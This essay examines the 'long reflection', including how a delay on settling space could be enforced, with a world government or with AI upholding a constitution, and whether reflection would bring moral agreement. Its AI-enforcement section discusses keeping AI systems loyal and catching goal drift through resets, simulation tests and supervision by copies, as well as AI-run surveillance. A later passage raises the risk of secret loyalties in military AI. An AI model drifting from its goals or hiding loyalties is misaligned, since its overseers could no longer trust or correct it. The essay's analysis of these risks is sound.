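Ord would prefer to avoid a world government because he fears that running the world as one big country could increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by making bad values permanent. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that humanity could better reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. The institutions for this might be improved versions of minor agencies, a reformed UN Security Council or something entirely new.

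The closest precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. When Bostrom wrote, 73 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them, which he credits partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. That is a good record for arms control, but a delay with nine defectors would have failed. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although the superpowers could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their weapons and both accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country agrees to a treaty, another may have changed its mind.

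The size of Ord's minimum depends on how hard the forbidden act is. Inspectors would only have to watch a few places if leaving the solar system took a launch site the size of a city, but they would have to watch a great many people if the equipment fit in a garage. Bostrom's example is a disease that one person could make and that would kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would then endanger everyone else, and other governments would have good reason to object. Ord's minimum might then be almost as intrusive as a world government.

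### A world government or a dominant state

Some scholars expect a world authority to emerge even if nobody wants one for the sake of a long reflection. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that theories from three major schools of international relations predict a world system of governance. They define this as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a voluntary union or a single world state.

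Realists hold that states compete for security because no authority stands above them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this too dangerous to continue. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that either civilisation would be destroyed or a world empire would take sole control of the weapons. Daniel Deudney later proposed a federal arrangement in which several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use nuclear weapons.

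Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour. The leading constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state could guarantee this recognition. He guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to tie countries together until war is practically impossible, as in the European Union. Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

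They argue that such a system would lower extinction risk by preventing wars between great powers and the arms races that make governments careless. The Soviet Union, for example, built a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Thorstad based his low estimate of what unity could achieve on the number of people in leaders' care. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from changing how states treat one another.

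The three schools agree less than this suggests. Deudney doubts that a centralised world state is the best protection, while Wendt thinks anything less would be unstable. Peace would also not be enough to maintain a delay. A union like the European Union, which Britain was free to leave, could not stop a member determined to settle the stars. Wendt's world state might be able to, because it would prevent states from opting out.

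The realist John Mearsheimer objects that states will not submit to institutions that more powerful states use as tools, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyber weapons have made distance less of an obstacle. They leave liberal critics to answer the first objection, although it is more serious for a delay that depends on consent.

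Deudney expects his system to be stable at least as long as nobody beyond Earth has independent political power. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars, which Ord's rule would probably allow, could therefore weaken the authority that was meant to enforce the delay. The paper is also limited because it considers only extinction, which a lasting world tyranny might be very good at preventing.

A dominant state or coalition could act without everyone's agreement. Bostrom observes that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would suffice for the narrow purpose of preventing disaster. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could create such a power, because a small lead might quickly grow into a decisive one. But a state powerful enough to enforce the delay on everyone else would also be free to end it early. Its leaders could decide that they already knew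 what was valuable and use the stars accordingly.

MacAskill is especially worried about a single dictator, because the people most likely to win that position are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and they would never have to listen to an opposing argument. A ruler could also start with temporary power and extend it. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. Ten such rounds would last 10,230 years. If each had a 90% chance of success (again an invented figure), the government would have about a 35% chance of completing all ten.

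### An AI that upholds a constitution

People could also have AI enforce the delay. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do everything a human can would make it feasible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Those goals could include maintaining the delay.

1. **Store the rules in minds.** A written constitution cannot explain what its authors would have thought about an unforeseen case. An AI could learn the rules by discussing many difficult cases with the founders, and later generations could consult it. If scientists learned to copy human brains into computers, the founders could even store copies of themselves.
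2. **Protect the copies.** Computers would keep several copies and correct any error by majority vote. If each of five copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of containing a particular error, the chance that most of them had it would be about one in 100 million. Keeping copies around the world would protect them from local disasters.
3. **Make the AI loyal.** Its builders would need a reliable way to make it pursue the constitution. The three researchers think this is probably possible with enough time, partly because a dominant institution would need only human-level AI and could ban rival systems that were faster but less trustworthy.
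4. **Prevent drift.** The working AI systems would keep learning, and that might change their goals. For important decisions, the institution could restart the original AI, explain the situation to several copies in different ways, and compare their answers. It could also reset other systems often, test them in simulations and have less experienced copies supervise them.
5. **Stop opponents.** Loyal AI systems would run the army, the police and essential industries. They would prevent anyone from building weapons able to destroy the institution, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

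The last step could require an enormous amount of surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme version, in which a human-level AI watches every person at all times. In 2022, renting computers roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Bostrom calculates that spending $140 a year on each person would take less than 1% of the world's output. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates a watcher would cost $140 a year after 11 to 36 years.

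Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid unfamiliar situations by stopping progress altogether. A reflection of 10,000 years on one planet is well within that range. But the easiest way to keep the institution stable might be to forbid any philosophical inquiry that could make its AI systems doubt their instructions, and this might ruin the reflection. An institution protecting the long reflection would have to resist new moral arguments itself, leave people free to develop them, and then give way when people reached a conclusion.

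The three researchers suggest designing an institution so that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, can change it. That could work for a delay, but the founders would have to define in advance what counts as a fair vote or genuine reflection. The AI might then keep applying their definition for thousands of years, even after people came to think it was wrong.

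AI could also strengthen Ord's more modest arrangement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI, without either country ruling the other. Each would need to verify that the other's systems had no secret loyalties, which would require a much better understanding of how AI works internally.

### The price of prevention

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals and solving global problems together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of economic output for more than a decade. He thinks the hypothesis could well be true but does not claim to have proved it.

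Bostrom supposes that somebody finds an easy way to destroy a city. If one person in a million would use it regardless of the consequences, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. To stop them, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI looked for suspicious behaviour and alerted officers who could send a drone or the police. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government with such powers would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

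Building the system and leaving it switched off would not remove the danger, since somebody could switch it on later. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He points out that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse project from being rushed through in a panic. Requiring several independent groups to approve each use, he adds, could make abuse harder. He leaves open whether such a system would be worth having overall.

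His argument supports enforcing security more strongly than enforcing the delay. He argues for the power to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Settling another star is different, because many decent people might want to do it.

Bryan Caplan worries that the remedy could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter he summarised on the economics blog Econlib (2005), he asks why totalitarian governments have not lasted longer. Part of his answer is that a regime can last only if it finds new leaders who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore sees technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government as the two great dangers.

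A worldwide constitution enforced by AI would combine both dangers. The AI would not age, and there would be no freer country left for comparison. Soldiers could not bring down the government by refusing orders, because they would be loyal machines. The enforcement would work the same way whether the constitution protected open debate or a dictator's wishes.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The forum overview *Stable totalitarianism* ranks this risk somewhat below the most pressing ones because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. But an enforcer strong enough to maintain a long reflection might already have taken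 the first step.

Caplan's 5% covers futures with and without a world government, so the risk would be higher if one emerged. If there is a one in four chance that one will, and totalitarianism could not cover the world without it, his estimate implies a 20% chance that a world government would become a lasting tyranny. The table compares the total risk over a thousand years with and without a world government. It assumes that a world government would cut the risk of other catastrophes tenfold, and ignores any risk of tyranny without one.

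| Risk of other catastrophes per century | Total risk without a world government | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 84% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 21% |

The assumptions are invented, but they show why Bostrom and Caplan could each be right in different circumstances. A world government might be worth its dangers when other risks are very high, but not when they are low. Those risks should already be low when the long reflection begins, so people could then try a weaker enforcer, unless only the world government was keeping the risks low.

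### How the delay could become permanent

A delay could also last too long even if no one planned a tyranny. Hanson argues that after centuries of preventing change, people would be used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the delay might continue forever. Felix Stocker, a critic whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

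To see how habit could have this effect, suppose there is a 10% chance of ending the delay in the first century, and that this chance falls by a tenth each century as people become more attached to it. These are invented numbers. The chance that the delay never ends is

0.9 × 0.91 × 0.919 × … ≈ 36%

The arithmetic is the same as for falling risk, except that the event becoming less likely is now one that humanity needs. The delay would have about an even chance of ending in the first thousand years. If it was still in force after that, it would have a 70% chance of lasting forever. By the hundredth century, when a 10,000-year reflection was due to finish, the chance of ending the delay would be only about three in a million per century. If the chance stayed at 10% per century, the delay would eventually end.

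If the long reflection postponed only radical steps, as Ord replied to Hanson, this decline would be less likely, because people whose medicine, art and politics kept changing would not become used to a static world. They might still become attached to the delay itself, especially if a hundred generations had learned that leaving the solar system was reckless. Some of Hanson's readers pointed out that societies changed very slowly for most of human history and that many people resist change even now. That would make a delay easier to maintain but also more likely to become permanent.

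A permanent delay might not count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if people could have ended it at any point. A civilisation could then stay within his risk budget for as long as the Earth was habitable and never do anything it had been preparing for.

Other readers replied that Hanson's complaint rests on different values. One argued that the world in his book *The Age of Em*, a future economy of copied human minds running on computers, would contain very little of what people now value. This reader argued that Hanson has no strong wish to steer the future by present human values, so he would see little benefit in a reflection designed to do that. Another thought a permanent delay was a worrying possibility but better than letting AI destroy humanity or letting economic competition transform what people value.

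In a comment that appears to be his, Hanson replies that he does have values, and that the world in his book probably contains more of what he cares about than the present one. He would prefer that world to an endless reflection. He also doubts that the limits people chose after reflecting would improve later ages, which is partly a disagreement about what reflection can achieve.

Hanson and his critics may rank these futures differently because they have different values, but that doesn't answer his argument that the delay might never end. Someone who hopes reflection will lead to a much better civilisation has more reason than Hanson to fear that people will keep reflecting and never build it.

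### Ways out

**A sunset clause** would end the delay on a fixed date unless people renewed it. It would answer the first half of Wei Dai's question about an AI pause in *The Long (Self-)Correction*: "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" But nobody knows how long the reflection needs, so the date might arrive before people were ready. Groups would also have centuries to prepare to race for the best star systems on the day the delay ended. An enforcer that liked its position could keep finding reasons to extend the delay. An AI enforcer could be built to stop on the fixed date, but it might then stop in the middle of an emergency.

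**Separate communities** would keep different ways of life available, so that people could see alternatives to their own. Communities with their own governments and armies might also resist an enforcer that became tyrannical, but they could break the delay more easily. Communities without that power would threaten the delay less, but the enforcer could abolish them whenever it chose. Requiring several authorities to approve each use of force has a similar drawback, because any one of them could block action against someone who broke the delay.

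Free migration would let people escape bad local governments, and MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that it would give some evidence of which societies are better. But it cannot protect people from a global authority enforcing the delay. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. During the long reflection, the only place beyond the authority's reach would be space, where they would not be allowed to go.

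Migration could also conflict with MacAskill's tentative suggestion to limit how populous any one country may become. A popular country that reached its limit would have to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live. People might rush to enter before it closed. If the United States and its allies are already strong enough to dominate the world, as one critic thinks possible, the rule could require them to stop immigration immediately and perhaps even deport people. Enforcing the limit could be much worse if births caused the growth.

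The same critic disputes MacAskill's comparison with competition law, which forbids certain unfair methods but generally allows a company to become a monopoly by making better products. A closer equivalent would stop countries from growing by conquest or slavery but allow growth from births and voluntary migration. This would be more humane, but it would not prevent one country from becoming strong enough to take control of the delay.

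**Falling thresholds** would address Hanson's veto directly. Ending the delay might require unanimity at first, then a large majority, and after several thousand years a simple majority. Suppose 20 groups of nations vote independently, each with a 90% chance of supporting a wise plan to end the delay and a 60% chance of supporting a rash one. The table shows how likely each plan is to pass.

| Votes required | Wise plan passes | Rash plan passes |
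|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 12% | 0.004% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 14 of 20 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 11 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 76% |

With these invented figures, requiring unanimity would usually block even a wise plan, while requiring 18 votes would probably let a wise plan pass and still stop nearly all rash ones. As the threshold fell further, supporters of a rash plan could wait until they needed fewer votes. A good threshold also depends on how much people come to agree. If each group had only a 60% chance of recognising a wise plan, no threshold could separate it from the rash one.

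## Whether people who reflect would come to agree

No voting rule can separate wise plans from rash ones unless reflection helps people tell them apart. Ord expects it will. In his reply to Wei Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argued that if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and gives the process long enough, "we should get there".

The hope is that people who reflect would come to hold the same moral view, that this view would be correct, and that they would act on it. Any of these three predictions could fail on its own. Everyone might settle on the same mistaken view, or find the correct one and not act on it, just as some people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

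In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill combine the three under the name "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". The motivation they mean is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone doesn't have it if they want to help the poor and would carry on in the same way after learning that something else mattered more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of convergence is unlikely even without an early disaster or lock-in. Many readers of their drafts were more hopeful, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

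Moorhouse and MacAskill think people would need to agree very closely, because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. Two groups could then agree on nearly everything and still see each other's ideal future as a huge loss. If many different futures would be about equally good, much looser agreement would be enough.

### What present agreement and past progress show

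People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters in itself, wants to cure diseases, and so does someone who thinks what matters is satisfying people's preferences. With much more powerful technology, the hedonist might want to create minds in a constant state of bliss with hardly any preferences left. The other person might see little value in such minds.

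People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Outward conformity can turn into sincere belief, so agreement sometimes reflects who had power rather than who had the better argument.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may still move far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The essay describes reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible moral views.

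Suppose that two people each take n random steps of equal length. The typical distance between them, measured in steps, is then

√(2n)

This is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that each step also takes both of them 1% of the way towards the same point. The typical distance levels off at

√(2 / (1 − 0.99²)) ≈ 10

however long they walk. Even a weak pull would therefore keep them fairly close together. The random walk explains why present agreement is poor evidence of future agreement, but it leaves open whether there is any pull towards a common view.

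Past moral progress might be evidence that people who reflect would come to agree. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved, and surveys show that values tend to shift in similar directions as countries industrialise. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that people today formed their values in the culture that resulted from these changes, so they naturally approve of the direction. They add that the changes could have been an accident of history. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy, in which case they might not survive in one that no longer needs human labour.

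Some moral views imply that the world has become worse in important ways. A total utilitarian, for example, could regret the fall in family size. If the average American woman had gone on having at least four children, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them living in comfort. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

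Much past progress also came from mistreated groups who protested and organised on their own behalf. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, even about conditions that wrong them. Many of the questions a long reflection would have to answer concern beings like these.

Ord's reading of history still has some support. People who change their minds after long thought can often explain the change in terms that their earlier selves would have found persuasive, which would be surprising if their views were changing at random. This suggests that reflection moves people somewhat toward similar views, at least when they share much of their culture. It doesn't show that this tendency is strong enough to produce agreement on how to use the galaxies, or that it would affect everyone.

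### Better information and greater wealth

Some moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent advisers to clear up many disputes like this, and to point out errors of reasoning that people would then recognise.

But people who make no such errors can still disagree if they start with different intuitions or trust different ways of reasoning. They may also not want to know whether their values are wrong. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A religious believer or an environmentalist might use an AI adviser in the same way.

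Other people might accept that reflection would change their values and still not want to act on the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person suspects that after countless years of thought they could no longer justify caring more about their partner than about a stranger. Few people would put the present back for that reason. Explaining the argument might not persuade them either, if it takes millions of years of thought to appreciate. The essay compares this to trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

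Greater wealth might make people more willing to do good. Most people's selfish wants become less pressing as they get richer, while there is always more good to do, so someone with only a slight wish to help others might eventually spend nearly everything on it. Present behaviour offers little support for this. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, because future decision-makers might be millions of times richer than people are now. But selfish wants might also grow with wealth, for example if some people want to collect galaxies or to have more monuments than their rivals.

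Patient people might also gain influence over time, since they save more and their savings grow. The long reflection would give this process thousands of years to work. But the process would favour anyone who cares about the distant future, including patient egoists and people devoted to a mistaken ideology.

### What realism and antirealism predict

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence faces a serious obstacle whichever view is correct.

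If realism is true, people have something to converge on. The arguments for the correct view might be stronger than those for its rivals, or people who had a valuable experience might directly recognize that it was good. But a truth that does not depend on human wishes could be strange, and people might have little desire to act on it. Internalists about moral judgment think that sincerely believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people might prefer not to find out the truth. Externalists think a person can hold the belief without any such motive, which would mean that a whole society could discover the truth and not care.

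Among antirealist views, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another from my point of view if I prefer it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everyone came to share my present preferences, which is very unlikely. A more sophisticated subjectivism appeals to what I would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. Agreement is then possible, but only if different people's ideal processes lead to the same preferences.

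Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who reflect would come to agree, because ethics has so many "free parameters", or details that a general theory leaves open. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to produce this agreement to two people "picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

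| | Would people agree? | Would they be right? | Would they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | More likely, if the truth has some pull | Possibly, though everyone could share a mistake | Doubtful, if the truth is alien to what people want |
| Subjectivism with ideal reflection | Unlikely, because so many details are open | Each person could be right by their own standard | More likely, because the standard comes from their own values |

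Many people take the middle position that humans would agree with one another after reflection but aliens and AI systems would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either broad convergence or almost no convergence. They argue that if human nature is too vague to settle the details, humans would agree only if something else settled them, and that might influence other kinds of minds as well. This argument depends on their belief that the details matter enormously. If many kinds of happy life are about equally good, human nature might settle enough for humans to agree.

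The outcome of a long reflection would itself be evidence about realism. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether realism is true. They think careful reflectors would have a 50% chance of agreeing if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the reflectors failed to agree, the probability of realism would fall to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

If people who reflect did agree, the probability of realism would rise to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that disagreement can count against realism without refuting it. Agreement would be strong evidence only if people had reached it independently, rather than by copying one another or picking up a mistaken idea that spread because it was unusually catchy.

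### Choosing how to reflect

Anyone who wants to know what people would value after reflection has to say what kind of reflection they mean. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is what people have available, and a strategy, which is how they use it. In Gloor's favourite environment, a person lives somewhere comfortable with a superintelligent adviser that tries not to favour any set of values. They can talk to simulated historical figures, or watch copies of themselves read the same philosophers in a different order.

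Even in such a place, people would have to make choices that could affect their conclusions. Someone who reflects alone may become lonely, but companions would influence them. The order in which they meet new arguments may matter, because people grow attached to principles that fit what they already believe. An adviser has to put things in some words rather than others. Gloor also worries about traps. A person might begin by studying different kinds of pleasure and then spend centuries in the simulations, having forgotten why they started. (Removing the pressures of ordinary life could change people's values too.)

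Gloor thinks that even open-minded people can't put off every conviction until they know more, because setting up the procedure already requires judgments about what to trust. He doubts that people are better at designing a long series of virtual experiments than at judging familiar moral questions. If he is right, they may reasonably form some convictions early. Someone who never forms any may finish with "under-defined" values, meaning that nothing about the person settles what they value.

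He illustrates this with a view of mountains in fog. Each mountain stands for a complete and coherent moral outlook. If the fog lifts and there is only one mountain, realism is true. If there are several, a person who has not chosen one loses nothing by continuing to look, in case a larger mountain lies behind those in view. But a person already committed to one would have to give up something they care about to become undecided again. Some people could therefore have good reason, by their own standards, to leave the reflection early.

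Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), asks what could make one procedure the right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Joe cannot understand. The patterns probably aren't conscious. The present Joe would rather create happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. If there is no independent moral truth, it is hard to say whether galaxy Joe has seen something important or has gone wrong.

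Someone who knows every fact still has to decide how much weight to give to simplicity, intuition or consistency, so full information does not solve the problem. People could use the procedure they now prefer, but their preferences may conflict, and they may later regret the choice. Using the procedure they would choose after proper reflection helps little, because they would first have to settle what proper reflection is. Checking whether people approve of a procedure after going through it is too weak a test, since brainwashing could leave its victims convinced that it had shown them the truth.

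Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* disagreed about whether a procedure for reflection could be mistaken. One imagined someone trying to factorise an enormous number by any method they liked. After a century, they have found only the factors 2 and 7. A hint helps them find another, but a hypnotist persuades them that the whole answer is 2 × 2. The commenter's point was that even the best method can miss something important, and that it has to distinguish help from manipulation. The other commenter replied that a number has the same prime factors whatever method anyone uses, whereas for a subjectivist the procedure itself determines the answer.

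Carlsmith accepts that many reasonable procedures might lead to similar results, or at least rule out the same absurd ones. But he concludes that people cannot always defer to the selves they might become, and "must actively create" themselves, often now. That makes it harder to treat the long reflection as a search for an answer that humanity's values already contain. Its organisers would influence the answer by deciding what people read, who advised them and when they stopped. They could get some idea of how large this influence was by letting separate groups use different methods. The choice of method would matter less if the groups agreed, but if they disagreed, there would be no neutral way to choose between their views.

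### What surveys and experiments show

Nobody has observed people reflecting on ethics for centuries under good conditions, so the available evidence comes from professional ethicists and from ordinary citizens who discussed politics for a weekend.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and rules, 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% virtue ethics, which emphasises good character. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 34% gave some other answer. Moral realism had more support, at 62%, against 26% for antirealism. But philosophers were almost evenly split on whether moral judgments necessarily motivate, with 41% for internalism, the view that they do, and 39% for externalism.

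They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary cases, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. So people can disagree about theory and still reach similar conclusions about how to act. But this agreement may partly reflect a shared political culture, and it concerns familiar human problems rather than what to do with other galaxies.

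The survey shows that professional training has not produced agreement on moral theory. It is weak evidence of what a longer inquiry could achieve. Bourget and Chalmers also tracked how philosophers' views had changed in the eleven years since a 2009 survey, but a long reflection might last centuries. Philosophers also make their careers partly by finding fault with one another's theories, and few have had more than a few decades to think.

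Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise makes moral judgments more stable. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. For a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

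Each participant rated two versions of a dilemma. In one, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or by dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor. Among people who read the sidetrack case first, 24% rated it the same as pushing the hiker, compared with 45% of those who read it second. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers, even those who specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion.

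The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the participant can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In scenarios like this, 32% of the philosophers preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when the same options were described by how many would "die".

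Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the dilemmas, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first one, but order and wording affected their answers just as much.

These results are a reason not to trust anyone's first reaction to a moral case, but a minute and a half of private thought is a poor model of a long reflection. Over many years, people would meet the same cases repeatedly, in different orders and wordings, and others could point out their contradictions. General principles may also be steadier than judgments about cases. In 2012, the order of the dilemmas changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The second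 study did not find this effect, with 59% endorsing the principle after one order and 62% after the other.

Discussion with other people might bring them closer to agreement than thinking alone. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report on America in One Room, an experiment that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 844 people who stayed at home. Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. After the discussions, their policy views were much less polarised and they felt much less hostile towards each other.

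The participants answered in private and nobody asked them to reach a consensus, so group pressure is a less likely explanation than it would be for a public vote. But according to the educational site PolicyEd (2022), people ultimately went back to their old views, though they were more likely to take part in civic life. A long reflection would last much longer than three days, so it might sustain the change in views, but perhaps only for as long as the organisers kept the discussions going.

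People can become less polarised without reaching moral agreement. Fishkin and colleagues counted a proposal as depolarised if the average Democrat and the average Republican ended up on the same side of it, even if the gap between them had grown. Some people may have changed their minds about a policy's effects rather than about what matters. The organisers also chose the topics, the briefings and the size of the groups, as the organisers of a long reflection would have to.

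### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree could still make a bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible. Suppose most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill as much space as possible with happy minds. The majority could keep this galaxy and let the minority have the others. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill suggested an early version of this idea in 2018, in which different parts of civilisation could pursue different goods.

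The minority could start with few resources. A rich collector can acquire most of the world's Julius Caesar coins with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people care less about the coins. In the same way, people who care about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, under the right conditions, this could work even if only one person in a million came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it.

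Trade is much harder when both sides always want more. Suppose two groups each own half of the galaxies, and each thinks that doubling the number put to its preferred use would be twice as good. Each starts with 50% of the value it would get from controlling all of them. Both can gain only if some combined use of a galaxy gives each side more than half the value of its own preferred use. If a society of very happy and very wise people gave each side 90% of that value, building it everywhere would raise both from 50% to 90%. If the best combination gave each side only 40%, they would do better to keep their galaxies separate.

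Groups with similar values may have less to trade than groups with different ones. Two people who worship different gods both want resources for worship, and neither benefits from the other's temple. Either might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect more people to want resources without limit once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

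Threats are a greater danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob is worse off whether he pays or not. If people sometimes carry out such threats, even a small number could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, that the rest produce one unit of value for each unit of resources, and that each unit spent on a threat does w units of harm. The total value is then

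0.99 − 0.01w

This is still 0.89 if w is 10, but negative once w exceeds 99. People with downside-focused views would probably choose a high value for w, and so might anyone who thinks it takes fewer resources to create extreme suffering than an equal amount of happiness.

The next table shows how Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would turn out, depending on which moral view is correct. Some views have a ceiling, which means that beyond some point more resources add almost no value.

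| If the correct view has | When people carry out some threats | When nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, and weighs good and bad about equally in a single total | A mostly great future seems likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, and gives bad things much more weight | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| A ceiling, and counts good and bad separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | Much more hopeful |
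| No ceiling | Uncertain at best | Still doubtful, unless other groups want compatible things |

They therefore think preventing threats deserves a great deal of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. But they are not sure that a legal system that could prevent them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. People might reasonably want such a system in place before the reflection ends, since by then groups will know exactly what their rivals would most hate to see.

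Trade also requires the people with the best values to have something to trade. Suppose 1% of people would come to hold the correct view, and a small group of leaders, chosen at random, controls the future. The chance that at least one leader would hold the view is about 10% with ten leaders, 63% with 100, and over 99.99% with 1,000. Real leaders are not a random sample, so the odds could be much worse. Early concentration of power could therefore leave no one to bargain for the correct view, however long people reflected afterwards. A world authority strong enough to enforce the long reflection could concentrate power in this way.

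Even if power is widely spread, a majority could ban something that only a minority values. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill notes that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as outlawing some of the best experiences that money can buy. He estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of the value it could have. His estimate in *What We Owe the Future* was below 1%, and the possibility of trade is a large part of why he became more hopeful. The newer estimate excludes the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

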